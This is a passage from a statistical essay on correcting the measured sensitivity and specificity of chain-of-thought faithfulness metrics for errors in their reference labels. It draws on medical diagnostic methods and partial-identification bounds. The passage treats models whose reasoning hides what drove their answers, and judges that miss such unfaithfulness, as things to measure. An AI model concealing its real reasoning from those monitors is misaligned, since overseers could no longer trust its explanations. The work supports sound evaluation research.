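Rechecking can also make a useless metric look informative. A metric that flags half of all explanations at random has a measured J of zero against the original labels. After a perfect recheck of its disagreements with those labels, its J is about 0.10. The ranking by J was protected because the original labels were the same for every metric. Rechecking gives each metric its own labels, which depend partly on its own verdicts.

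Medical researchers still use the method. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a study of a test for respiratory viruses, first reports plain agreement with an existing test. The researchers then ran a third test on samples where the first two disagreed, and took the majority result of the three, including the test under evaluation, as the new standard. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows the FDA's advice instead. It reports what an investigation of the disagreements found, but leaves the original figures unchanged.

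### Rechecking a sample from every cell

The FDA accepts a recheck that includes some of the agreements. Researchers can recheck a random sample of all cases, or all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. They use each sample to estimate how many cases in its cell are truly positive.

In the running example, a perfect judge might review all 248 disagreements and 100 explanations from each of cells a and d. On average, about 3.3% of the sample from cell a would be faithful and 1.7% of the sample from cell d unfaithful. These rates imply 204 truly unfaithful explanations in all of cell a and 9 in all of cell d. The disagreements contain another 36 truly unfaithful explanations that the metric flagged and 51 that it passed, for a total of 300. The estimated sensitivity is (204 + 36)/300 = 0.80, which is the true value, and the same method also gives the true specificity.

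The scaling is essential because the 448 rechecked explanations include every disagreement but less than a third of the agreements. If the researchers pooled them without scaling, they would get a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.48.

The estimate is right on average but can be imprecise. Each unfaithful explanation found in the sample from cell d represents 5.4 in the full cell. About one time in six, the sample would contain none, and the estimated sensitivity would be about 0.82. If the sample contained four, the estimate would be about 0.77. The FDA noted in its draft that the necessary sample is sometimes so large that applying the better standard to every case would be simpler.

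The method also needs a better standard to recheck labels against. Researchers who label chains with text patterns could ask people to read a sample and decide whether each chain acknowledges the hint, which would measure the metric's accuracy at detecting acknowledgment. It is harder to judge whether the hint drove the answer, and human readers might make the same mistakes about that as the metric does.

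## Correcting with known label error rates

Researchers who already know how often their labels are wrong, perhaps from an earlier study of the same annotators, don't need to recheck the explanations in the test set against a better standard. They can estimate the metric's true sensitivity and specificity with a formula that uses the two-by-two table and the labels' sensitivity and specificity.

The main argument for correcting is that reading the raw figures as accuracies also requires an assumption about the labels. Reading 211/290 as a sensitivity assumes that the labels never flag a faithful explanation, which is almost certainly false. Calling the figure "positive agreement" avoids that assumption, but the figure then no longer measures the metric's accuracy. A corrected estimate can measure it and can show that a metric is more accurate than its labels. Researchers can also compare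 corrected estimates across test sets with different prevalence.

The correction is valid only if the metric's errors are independent of the labels' errors within each class and the label error rates are correct.

### Deriving the estimators

We start with the g explanations that the metric flagged. Suppose that x of them are truly unfaithful and the other g − x are faithful. The labels wrongly pass a share 1 − SeL of the unfaithful ones and rightly pass a share SpL of the faithful ones. Under conditional independence, these shares are the same among flagged explanations as in the whole test set, so the number that the metric flags and the labels pass is

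b = x(1 − SeL) + (g − x) × SpL

which rearranges to

x × (SeL + SpL − 1) = g × SpL − b

We can do the same with the whole test set. If D of the N explanations are truly unfaithful, the number with faithful labels is f = D(1 − SeL) + (N − D) × SpL, and therefore

D × (SeL + SpL − 1) = N × SpL − f = N(SpL − 1) + e

The metric's sensitivity is x/D. The labels' Youden's index multiplies both x and D, so it cancels, leaving

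sensitivity = (g × SpL − b) / (N(SpL − 1) + e)

The same argument, starting with the h explanations that the metric passed, gives

specificity = (h × SeL − c) / (N × SeL − e)

and D/N gives the prevalence:

prevalence = (N(SpL − 1) + e) / (N(SeL + SpL − 1))

Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) published these estimators for medical tests. They give the true values in the running example, where the metric flagged 380 explanations and the labels have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected sensitivity is (380 × 0.95 − 169)/(290 − 50) = 192/240, or 0.80. The corrected specificity is (620 × 0.85 − 79)/(850 − 290) = 448/560, also 0.80, and the prevalence is 240/800, or 0.30.

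Gart and Buck's estimators from 1966 look quite different. If P is the estimated prevalence and JL is the labels' Youden's index, their sensitivity is

[SpL × a/N + (1 − SpL) × d/N − (1 − SpL)(SpL − P × JL)] / (P × JL)

The prevalence formula makes P × JL equal to (N(SpL − 1) + e)/N, so SpL − P × JL is f/N. If we multiply the top and bottom by N, the top becomes SpL × a − (1 − SpL)(f − d). Since f − d is b, and a + b is g, this equals g × SpL − b. The two estimators are therefore the same. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues work through the algebra for both sensitivity and specificity, and Sherwin found that a third derivation, from patient counts, also agrees.

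The corrected sensitivity uses only the labels' specificity, because only wrong positive labels distort the measured sensitivity. Likewise, only wrong negative labels distort the measured specificity, so correcting it requires only the labels' sensitivity. A researcher who only wants to know how much unfaithful reasoning a metric catches therefore needs just the labels' specificity, and can estimate it from faithful explanations alone. Estimating the prevalence requires both the labels' sensitivity and their specificity.

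### When the assumed rates are wrong

Here is what the formulas give for the table of the running example when a researcher puts in different rates:

| Assumed label specificity | Corrected sensitivity | Assumed label sensitivity | Corrected specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 (true) | 0.80 | 0.85 (true) | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
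| 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.01 |

If the assumed label specificity is too low by 0.05, the corrected sensitivity is too high by 0.11. If it is too low by 0.10, the corrected sensitivity is 1.10, which is impossible. The corrected specificity changes less here because faithful explanations outnumber unfaithful ones. In both cases, a researcher who is too pessimistic about the labels will make the metric look better than it is. A metric's designers should therefore not be the ones to guess the error rates of its labels.

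The impossible values provide a partial check on the inputs. The corrected sensitivity is at most 1 only if g × SpL − b is no greater than N(SpL − 1) + e, which simplifies to

SpL ≥ d/h

Similarly, the corrected specificity is at most 1 only if

SeL ≥ a/g

In the example, the labels' specificity must be at least 541/620, or 0.873, and their sensitivity at least 211/380, or 0.555. Specificity can't be lower because 87.3% of the 620 explanations that the metric passed are labeled faithful. Even if all 620 were truly faithful, labels with a specificity of 0.85 would be expected to mark only 85% of them as faithful.

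Sherwin gives an example that fails this check. A reference test calls 50 of 110 patients diseased, and the new test agrees on 38 of those and on 48 of the other 60. For a reference sensitivity of 0.75 and specificity of 0.90, Sherwin reports a corrected specificity of 1.00, but the unrounded value is 33/32.5, or 1.015. The reference confirms only 38 of the new test's 50 positive results, so the reference's sensitivity would have to be at least 0.76 for the corrected specificity not to exceed 1.

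The rates can pass this check and still be wrong. In the running example, an assumed label specificity of 0.90 passes but overstates the sensitivity by 0.11. Correct rates can also fail by chance in small samples, most often when the metric is very good. If a metric had perfect sensitivity, the expected value of d/h would equal the labels' specificity, so about half of all samples would fail the check.

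### How precise the corrected figures are

A correction removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. In the running example, the sensitivity formula subtracts 50 from the 290 positive labels, leaving a denominator of 240. If the researcher knows the labels' specificity exactly, the standard error of the corrected sensitivity is about 0.031, compared with 0.026 for the uncorrected figure.

The correction increases the standard error much more when unfaithful explanations are rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the labels flag 90 of 1,000 explanations on average. The formula again subtracts 50, which leaves 40. The number of positive labels typically varies by about 9 from one sample to the next, which is 10% of 90 but more than 20% of 40. The standard error of the corrected sensitivity rises to about 0.14, and roughly one sample in nine would give a value above 1. The uncorrected sensitivity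 has a standard error of only 0.05, but it is centered on 0.48 when the true sensitivity is 0.80.

The denominator equals D × (SeL + SpL − 1), so it shrinks when there are fewer unfaithful explanations or the labels are less accurate. Researchers can enlarge it by using a test set with more unfaithful explanations, as long as the metric and the labels are as accurate on the added explanations as on the original ones.

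The labels' error rates are usually estimates too. A small error in the assumed label specificity changes the corrected sensitivity by about

(g − N × sensitivity) / (N(SpL − 1) + e)

times as much. In the running example this is (380 − 800)/240, or −1.75, so if the assumed specificity is 0.01 too low, the corrected sensitivity is about 0.018 too high. At a prevalence of 5% the multiplier is −14, and the same error of 0.01 shifts the result by 0.14.

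Suppose a team estimated the labels' specificity from 200 explanations known to be faithful, with a standard error of about 0.015. In the running example, this raises the standard error of the corrected sensitivity from 0.031 to 0.041. At a prevalence of 5%, an error of 0.015 would shift the corrected sensitivity by about 0.2, making the correction close to useless. A larger test set would not reduce this part of the uncertainty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about human labels used to audit model answers: eventually, precision depends on how well the auditors know the humans' reliability and not on how many answers they audit.

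A bootstrap can account for both kinds of uncertainty. The researcher draws N explanations from the test set with replacement and makes a new two-by-two table. They also draw new values for the labels' sensitivity and specificity, with a spread that reflects the size of the study those rates came from. They put the table and the rates into the formulas, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

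*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method to correct a related quantity. GPT-5.4 judged whether items written by different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds, the study redrew the 82 papers and also redrew the two recognition rates from binomial distributions with sample sizes of 70 and 94. Redrawing whole papers accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same paper. A faithfulness study with several explanations per question should redraw whole questions for the same reason.

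If the study that measured the labels' accuracy found no errors, every binomial draw will return a rate of exactly 1, and the interval will be too narrow. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each rate. Researchers who cut off impossible values at 0 or 1 should also report how many rounds produced them, since a large share suggests a problem with the inputs.

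### Simulations and clinical data

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tried the Staquet estimators on their simulated studies, which had a prevalence of 30%. They drew 200 random samples at each study size and gave the formulas the reference test's true error rates. The corrected figures were right on average whether the reference was better than the new test, worse, or equally good. When the new test was better, though, the average sensitivity was slightly above the true value of 0.90 at sample sizes of 200 or less.

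They then varied the prevalence from 0 to 1. The estimates stayed correct over most of the range but not near the ends. At a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was about 5 trillion, probably because the denominator in a few samples would have been exactly zero without rounding error.

A supplement to the paper counts how many of the 200 samples gave an impossible sensitivity or specificity:

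| Sample size | Prevalence 10% | 20% | 50% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 33 | 3 | 42 | 57 |
| 200 | 44 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 58 |
| 500 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues conclude that impossible results are a danger when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. The range is wider in small samples, since by their own counts a sixth of the samples of 50 gave impossible results at a prevalence of 20%.

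The corrections also failed when the two tests made related errors. In one simulation, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, the reference test had 0.90 for both, and their errors were positively correlated in both healthy and diseased patients. The corrected figures were wrong on average, and they changed with prevalence even though the new test's accuracy did not. The Staquet estimators did fairly well when the correlation was close to zero. For dependent tests, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suggest a latent class model, which treats the true condition as unobserved and can include a term for shared errors.

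Their real example comes from Mathews, Cachay and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Anal Cytology*, who compared cell samples with biopsies in 261 patients with HIV to see how well the cell samples detected precancerous lesions. Both tests were positive in 40 patients and both negative in 177. Each was positive alone in 22. An earlier study had put the sensitivity of the biopsy at 0.74 and its specificity at 0.91. The uncorrected sensitivity of the cell samples is 40/62, or 0.65, and their uncorrected specificity is 177/199, or 0.89. Correction raises these to 0.89 and 0.96. (The same inputs give a prevalence of 22.7%, not the 27% that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report.)

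A doctor might treat a test that catches 89% of lesions differently from one that catches 65%, so the uncertainty in the corrected figure matters. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.95, calculated as if 0.89 were an ordinary proportion of 62 patients. Allowing for the smaller denominator, which is 38.5 after correction, raises the standard error from 0.04 to about 0.10 and gives an interval from about 0.69 to beyond 1. This still treats the biopsy's error rates as exact. If the biopsy's specificity were 0.93, the corrected sensitivity would be 0.82, and if the specificity were 0.89, the sensitivity would be almost 1.00. The data suggest that the uncorrected 0.65 is too low, but they don't establish that the true sensitivity is 0.89.

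Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also reanalyzed a study of two fluorescence devices for finding tooth decay, with visual inspection as the reference. For deep decay, which the inspection found in about 5% of teeth, the corrected sensitivities were 1.04 and 1.09, both above 1. The check predicts this, because the inspection passed 341 of the 342 teeth that the first device passed, or 99.7%, which is more than the inspection's assumed specificity of 99.5%.

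For early decay, inspection classified 92% of teeth as decayed, although its assumed sensitivity was only 0.796, so the estimated prevalence was 1.2. Correction lowered the specificity of one device from 0.81 to 0.04. The corrected value is meaningless because it is the ratio of two negative numbers, even though it falls within the valid range for a specificity. The check on label sensitivity detects the problem, because a/g is 0.976, which is above the assumed 0.796.

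### The disputed Brenner correction

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared the Staquet estimators with a second method, which they attribute to a 1996 paper by Hermann Brenner on correcting errors in exposure data. They give its corrected sensitivity as

[q × SeL × (apparent sensitivity) + (1 − q)(1 − SpL)(1 − apparent specificity)] / [q × SeL + (1 − q)(1 − SpL)]

where q is the share of cases that the reference calls positive. The method did badly. Its results were usually further from the truth than the uncorrected figures, and the paper concludes that it would be better not to correct at all than to use it.

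Sherwin objects that this is probably a misreading, saying that Brenner gave equations for calculating a test's apparent accuracy from its true accuracy but never solved them for true accuracy.

The algebra supports this objection. The expression is the formula we derived earlier for apparent sensitivity, with apparent values in place of the true ones. That formula converts true values into apparent ones, so using it on apparent values applies the bias a second time. It returns the true values only when the reference is perfect and there is nothing to correct.

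In the running example, the true sensitivity is 0.80 and the apparent sensitivity is 0.728. The supposed correction lowers the apparent figure to (211 × 0.85 + 169 × 0.05)/(290 × 0.85 + 710 × 0.05) = 187.8/282, or 0.67. The true specificity is also 0.80, and the formula lowers the apparent specificity from 0.76 to 0.73. As long as the metric appears to do better than chance, the formula cannot raise either figure. In the cell-sample data, it lowered the sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.50.

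The simulations therefore show that the Staquet estimators work under the stated conditions and that the second formula makes the bias worse by applying it again instead of correcting it. According to Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the tooth decay study used the second formula for its results. Anyone who writes code for a correction can catch this mistake by choosing true values, calculating the expected table from them, and checking that the code recovers those values.

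### Correcting a rate instead of an accuracy

Many papers that correct for the errors of model judges use a formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It estimates how common a condition is, not how accurate a test is:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the prevalence formula from the Staquet set, with e/N as the apparent rate. It works with any classifier whose error rates are known. In the running example, the labels flag 29% of explanations, which corrects to (0.29 − 0.05)/0.80, or 30%. The metric flags 38%, which corrects to (0.38 − 0.20)/0.60, also 30%. Researchers need this formula to find out how often a model's explanations are unfaithful, but they can't use it to measure the metric's accuracy, because that accuracy is one of its inputs.

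Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for studies in which a model judges whether answers are right. They measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a small set of answers with human labels, then use them to correct the judge's verdicts on a large set. On human votes about which of two chatbot responses was better, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models they tested, and their 95% intervals contained the right value 95% to 99% of the time. They treat the human labels as the truth, so errors in those labels carry over into the corrected rate.

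The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the judge's Youden's index (J), so a weak judge produces very wide intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the formula with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average on all the data and subtracts the average difference between judge and humans on a labeled sample. The comparison used human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, and two judges with J between 0.14 and 0.46. With human labels for a tenth of the data, the 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen formula were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which barely narrows down a rate between 0 and 1. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave intervals about 0.3 wide.

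The Rogan–Gladen formula is still useful despite its wide intervals. Chen and colleagues drew their labeled sample at random from the data they wanted to describe. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labeled sample has a different true rate from that of the target data, but the Rogan–Gladen formula does not, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Faithfulness researchers may often have such a mismatch, because planting hints can produce a set with far more unfaithful explanations than ordinary use would.

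The error rates also have to refer to the same unit as the data. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that monitor customer transactions, found that a judge caught about a fifth of known problem patterns. The paper uses that figure to illustrate how far the judge might undercount problems in single turns of a conversation, but warns that the two are different quantities. In faithfulness research, the equivalent mistake would be to measure how often annotators mislabel single reasoning steps and use that rate to correct labels for whole explanations. *Catching One in Five* also argues that we learn nothing about the true rate from a judge that reports no problems. This is right when the judge's sensitivity is unknown and may be zero, but if the judge reliably caught one problem in five, a thousand turns without an alarm would be good evidence that problems were rare.

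### Corrections in faithfulness research

As of December 2026, no published faithfulness study appears to have used the Gart–Buck or Staquet estimators. Young defines a model's faithfulness rate as the raw share of chains that a classifier labels faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests reasoning models with a similar pipeline of text patterns and judges. It says that hand-labeling more than 3,000 cases would cost too much, and it checks the pipeline by measuring its agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.

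The closest published match is an appendix by Choi and colleagues on model judges that mark answers right or wrong. They assume the judge's errors are independent of the human labelers' errors and write the two observed shares, corresponding to a/N and b/N, as a pair of equations in the judge's true rates. Solving them gives the Staquet result. They didn't need to apply it because their experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers.

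The results in *Lie to Me* suggest that a single correction for a whole faithfulness test set could be wrong. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the pipeline labeled 2.7% of chains unfaithful and Sonnet labeled 46.1%. For another type, grader hints, the figures were 19.4% and 22.3%. The two classifiers disagree about which type produced more unfaithful reasoning, and chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. As with the conflicting model rankings in Young's data, either at least one classifier's error rates vary, in this case by type of hint, or the two classifiers measure different things. Researchers would need separate error rates for each type of hint.

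We can still try the correction on a published result, the GPT-4o-mini judge's AUROC of 0.782 against the annotators of *FaithCoT-Bench*. To undo the effect of independent label errors, we divide the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the shrinkage factor derived earlier. If the annotators had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor would be 0.81 and the judge's true AUROC would be 0.85. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, the true AUROC would be 0.93, and with a specificity of 0.85 it would be 1.08, which is impossible. Nobody has measured the annotators' specificity, and a difference of a few points would change the conclusion from a fairly good judge to an excellent one.

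Other conclusions depend less on the exact label error rate. On the opinion hints in Young's data, the pipeline's apparent sensitivity against Sonnet's labels was only 5.8%. If Sonnet wrongly flagged 20% of faithful chains, and its errors were independent of the pipeline's, the corrected sensitivity would still be only 8.1%. It would reach 50% only if Sonnet had wrongly flagged about 43% of faithful chains. Independence is doubtful here because the pipeline also uses language models as judges. But if it holds even roughly, the pipeline misses most of the reasoning that is unfaithful by Sonnet's criterion.

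## Bounding accuracy when less is known

A correction gives a single number because it assumes that the metric's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. Researchers who doubt this assumption can drop it and report a range instead. In the running example, if we know the labels' error rates but assume nothing about shared errors, the metric's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.587 to 0.853 and its specificity anywhere from 0.709 to 0.823. People who favor this approach think that researchers should claim only what follows from their data and from assumptions they can defend. The identified set contains every accuracy consistent with the data and those assumptions.

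In an early attempt, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (1981), Thibodeau bounded the bias by assuming that the two tests were positively correlated and that the reference was at least as accurate as the new test. The second assumption is a problem for anyone hoping to show that the new test is better. Emerson, Waikar and colleagues needed neither assumption in *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (2018). While evaluating a biomarker for acute kidney injury, they derived separate bounds for sensitivity and specificity from the reference test's known error rates. Obradović (2022; fourth version 2024) proved that these bounds are the narrowest possible and that sensitivity and specificity can't vary independently within them.

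Emerson and colleagues also showed that a given two-by-two table is compatible with conditional independence only for some values of prevalence. In the running example, these values run from about 19% to 52%, provided the metric and the labels both do better than chance. At 19%, both would have to catch every unfaithful explanation, and at 52%, neither could flag a faithful one. A researcher with good reason to think only 10% of these explanations were unfaithful would have to drop the assumption of conditional independence, even without knowing any error rates.

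### Deriving the bounds

The derivation assumes that the explanations are a random sample, that they include both faithful and unfaithful ones, and that we know the labels' sensitivity and specificity. It also assumes that the labels do better than chance.

The prevalence formula from the previous section gives the number of unfaithful explanations, D, which is 300 in the running example. The formula uses only the labels, so it doesn't require independence. The labels' error rates then give the same four groups as before. The labels flag 255 of the unfaithful explanations and miss 45, and they flag 35 of the faithful ones and pass 665.

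We also know that the metric flagged 211 of the 290 explanations with positive labels and 169 of the 710 with negative labels. We don't know how many of these flagged explanations are truly unfaithful.

The metric flagged 211 of the 290 explanations with positive labels. All 211 could be unfaithful, and at least 176 must be, because only 35 of the 290 are faithful. The metric also flagged 169 of the 710 explanations with negative labels. At most 45 of these are unfaithful, because only 45 of the 710 are. There may be none, because the other 665 are faithful and could account for all 169 flags.

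Adding the two groups together, the metric flagged between 176 and 256 of the 300 unfaithful explanations. This gives a sensitivity between 0.587 and 0.853. In general,

lowest sensitivity = [max(0, a − (N − D)(1 − SpL)) + max(0, b − (N − D) × SpL)] / D

highest sensitivity = [min(a, D × SeL) + min(b, D(1 − SeL))] / D

Obradović calls these bounds sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions. The proof uses the fact that the metric's results on positive labels do not limit its results on negative labels, so any count allowed in one group can occur with any count allowed in the other. Every sensitivity in the range could therefore have produced this table.

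The cross-tabulation makes the range informative. If we knew only that the metric flagged 380 explanations and that 300 explanations in the full set were unfaithful, its sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Why the identified set is a line

The metric flagged 380 explanations in total. If x of them are unfaithful, the other 380 − x are false alarms, and the specificity is 1 − (380 − x)/700. Each additional unfaithful explanation among the 380 means one fewer false alarm, so sensitivity and specificity rise together:

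specificity = 0.457 + 0.429 × sensitivity

The identified set is the line segment from (0.587, 0.709) to (0.853, 0.823) on a graph of specificity against sensitivity. It excludes most of the rectangle formed by the separate bounds on sensitivity and specificity. For example, the metric can't have the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity. The apparent sensitivity of 0.728 and the apparent specificity of 0.762 are each within their own bounds, but they are ruled out as a pair because a sensitivity of 0.728 requires a specificity of 0.769.

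We can also describe the line by the number of mistakes that the metric shares with the labels. Let m be the number of explanations that both get wrong. Then

sensitivity = (256 − m)/300

specificity = (576 − m)/700

Eighty labels are wrong, so m is between 0 and 80. Under conditional independence, m is 16 and both figures are 0.80. The range for sensitivity has a width of 80/300, or 0.267. In general, the width is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of unfaithful explanations, unless a limit in the formulas narrows it.

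Unlike agreement figures, the bounds sometimes show whether the metric is more accurate than its labels. In this example, the labels certainly have the higher specificity, at 0.95 against at most 0.823 for the metric. The metric could have the higher sensitivity only if it shared none of the labels' mistakes, and it would then detect 256 unfaithful explanations while the labels detect 255. Obradović proved that bounds from a single study can sometimes show that a new test has higher sensitivity or higher specificity than its reference, but can never show both.

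The shape of the set matters when researchers use the metric to estimate how common unfaithfulness is elsewhere. Suppose the metric flags 50% of a new sample of explanations and is as accurate there as in the original study. Putting each point on the line into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence between 48% and 71%, compared with 37% to 79% for the rectangle. If the metric flags 38% of the new sample, as it did in the original study, every point on the line gives a prevalence of exactly 30%, while the rectangle gives 16% to 50%.

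### Assuming that the metric shares the labels' mistakes

Researchers can narrow the range if they know something about how the metric's errors are related to the labels' errors. Valenstein discussed tests with "highly correlated" errors without defining the term. Obradović turned the idea into an assumption called the tendency to wrongly agree, which means that when the labels are wrong about an explanation, the metric is at least as likely to be wrong as right. Researchers can assume this for unfaithful explanations, faithful ones or both.

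In medicine, the usual reason to expect shared mistakes is that both tests depend on the same sample. A swab that picked up no virus will probably produce two false negatives. Fluent writing may similarly lead a model judge and a human annotator to make the same mistake.

If we make the assumption for both classes in the running example, the metric must miss at least half of the 45 unfaithful explanations that the labels miss, and flag at least half of the 35 faithful ones that they wrongly flag. It therefore shares at least 40 of the labels' 80 mistakes. The upper limits fall to 216/300, or 0.720, for sensitivity and 536/700, or 0.766, for specificity. The lower limits don't change, because they already describe a metric that shares all 80 mistakes. If the assumption holds, the apparent sensitivity of 0.728 and the corrected value of 0.80 are both too high.

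Making the assumption only for unfaithful explanations gives upper limits of 0.778 and 0.791. A researcher could also assume the opposite, that the metric works so differently from the labels that it is usually right when they are wrong. The metric then shares at most 40 mistakes with them, and its sensitivity is between 0.720 and 0.853.

These assumptions can be false, and the bounds may then exclude the true value. We built the running example with independent errors, so the metric shares only 16 of the labels' mistakes and its true sensitivity is 0.80. Assuming a tendency to wrongly agree gives a range whose upper end is 0.720, below the true value. A researcher couldn't tell from the table that the assumption is false, because a metric that shared 60 of the mistakes and had a sensitivity of 0.653 would produce the same four counts.

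### When the label error rates are uncertain

So far we have assumed that we know the labels' error rates exactly. Suppose we know only that the labels' sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.90 and their specificity between 0.92 and 0.98. We can calculate a line segment for each pair of values in these ranges and keep every accuracy that appears on at least one segment. Obradović proved that the result is again the smallest possible set. The segments now fill a region of the graph that is still not a rectangle.

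| What we assume | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Label rates known, errors independent | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Label rates known, tendency to wrongly agree | 0.587 to 0.720 | 0.709 to 0.766 |
| Label rates known, nothing about shared errors | 0.587 to 0.853 | 0.709 to 0.823 |
| Label rates within the ranges, errors independent | 0.753 to 0.860 | 0.785 to 0.818 |
| Label rates within the ranges, nothing about shared errors | 0.529 to 0.924 | 0.681 to 0.847 |

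The sensitivity range is 0.107 wide when only the label error rates are uncertain, and 0.267 wide when only the shared errors are. A team with these results would therefore learn more from finding out whether the metric repeats the labels' mistakes than from measuring the label error rates more precisely.

The method still needs some knowledge of the labels. Obradović quotes Emerson and colleagues' warning that comparison with a reference test is futile when researchers know very little about the reference. Bounds also let researchers detect some wrong assumptions. The share of positive labels must lie between one minus the labels' specificity and their sensitivity. If it doesn't, at least one of the assumed rates is wrong, or all the explanations are of one kind.

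### Adding sampling error

In a real study, chance variation in the counts also shifts the estimated ends of the range. With 1,000 explanations, each end of the sensitivity range in our example has a standard error of about 0.026. A simple way to allow for this is to extend both ends by 1.645 standard errors, which gives 0.54 to 0.90. The multiplier is 1.645 rather than the usual 1.96 because the range is so wide that the true value can't be close to both ends at once. A larger sample would shrink these extensions but not the original range of 0.587 to 0.853.

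Obradović uses a more careful method that treats sensitivity and specificity together. The bounds can be written as six inequalities and an equation for the line. For each of about 100,000 possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity, a computer tests whether the observed counts are compatible with all seven conditions, using a threshold set by resampling the data 500 times. The pairs that pass form a confidence set, which in large samples contains any given point of the identified set with at least 95% probability.

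This guarantee assumes that none of the four cells has a probability close to zero. Some faithfulness data may not meet this assumption. In the table we made from Young's data, only 2 of 2,034 chains were flagged by the pipeline and passed by Sonnet.

If the label error rates come from a separate validation study, they also have sampling error. To account for this, Obradović calculates a 97.47% confidence set for the label rates, uses it as the range of possible rates, and then calculates a 97.47% confidence set for the metric's accuracy. The overall confidence is at least 0.9747 × 0.9747, or 95%.

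### A rapid COVID-19 test

Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, Abbott's rapid antigen test for COVID-19. The FDA required makers of antigen tests to compare them with PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material but miss some infections. Abbott's study included 460 people who had developed symptoms within the previous seven days.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen positive | 99 | 5 |
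| Antigen negative | 18 | 338 |

The antigen test missed 18 of the 117 people with positive PCR results, an apparent false negative rate of 15.4%. The rate was 8.3% in the interim results, which the FDA used when it authorized the test. Abbott's instructions for users include both sets of results, and public statements presented them as measures of true accuracy.

Obradović assumed that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, since laboratory checks had found no reaction to other pathogens. The 117 positive results then imply that 130 people were infected. The antigen test certainly caught 99 of them and may have caught up to 5 more, because 5 people tested positive on it alone. It therefore missed between 26 and 31 infected people, which Obradović reports as a false negative rate of 20% to 23.9%. Even the lower end is more than twice the interim figure. The study's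 apparent sensitivity and specificity, taken as a pair, also fall outside the 95% confidence set.

Obradović also assumed that the two tests tend to wrongly agree on infected people, because both use the same kind of swab. This assumption made no difference here, because under it the antigen test can catch at most half of the 13 infections that PCR missed, and there were only 5 extra positives. In data on 877 people without symptoms from an independent study, it roughly halved the range, from 28.8%–38.1% to 33.1%–38.1%.

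The Staquet estimators would have been misleading for BinaxNOW. If PCR gives no false positives, they leave the sensitivity at 84.6%. That would require the antigen test to have caught 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed, but only 5 people tested positive on the antigen test and negative on PCR. The estimators also give an impossible specificity of 1.02. If PCR does detect 90% of infections, the likely explanation is that the two tests tend to miss the same people, although chance may have contributed.

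The 90% sensitivity is the least certain of the assumptions. One of its two sources, a Canadian study that retested negative samples from people who tested positive soon afterward, had to assume that its retests were perfect. Most of the data sets in a 2020 review suggested a lower sensitivity. If the true value is between 80% and 90%, the range for the antigen test's false negative rate widens to between 20% and 32.3%. If it is above 90% but below 100%, the false negative rate is lower, but Obradović found that it would still be higher than the apparent 15.4%.

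### Are wide bounds useful?

Emerson and colleagues found that bounds were tight enough to be useful in some cases and "quite wide" in others. Faithfulness researchers may often face wide bounds, because unfaithful explanations can be rare.

In our earlier example with a prevalence of 5%, 100 of the 2,000 explanations were unfaithful and 110 labels were wrong. The metric's sensitivity could then be anything from 0 to 1, which doesn't help a team decide whether to use the metric.

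The Staquet estimators give a sensitivity of 0.80 for the same table. The table and the label rates are consistent with any sensitivity from 0 to 1, so only the assumption of independence narrows the answer to 0.80. The team should use this corrected figure if it has good reason to assume independence. Otherwise, the study can't determine the metric's sensitivity, as the bounds show.

A future study could narrow the range by using labels with higher specificity. The width of the range depends on the number of wrong labels per unfaithful explanation, and 95 of the 110 wrong labels were on faithful explanations. Raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.995 would narrow the range for sensitivity to between 0.60 and 0.85. Adding more explanations with the same label accuracy and prevalence wouldn't narrow it.

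Even fairly wide bounds can answer some questions. The metric in the original running example, which we called metric C when we compared it with metric D, has a Youden's index between 0.30 and 0.68, so we know it does better than chance. D's index is between 0.03 and 0.41. The ranges overlap, so we can't be sure that C's index is higher. Without independence, D's could even be higher, if C shared all the labels' mistakes and D shared none. But C's specificity is at least 0.709 and D's is at most 0.539, so a team that mainly wants to avoid false alarms can still choose C.

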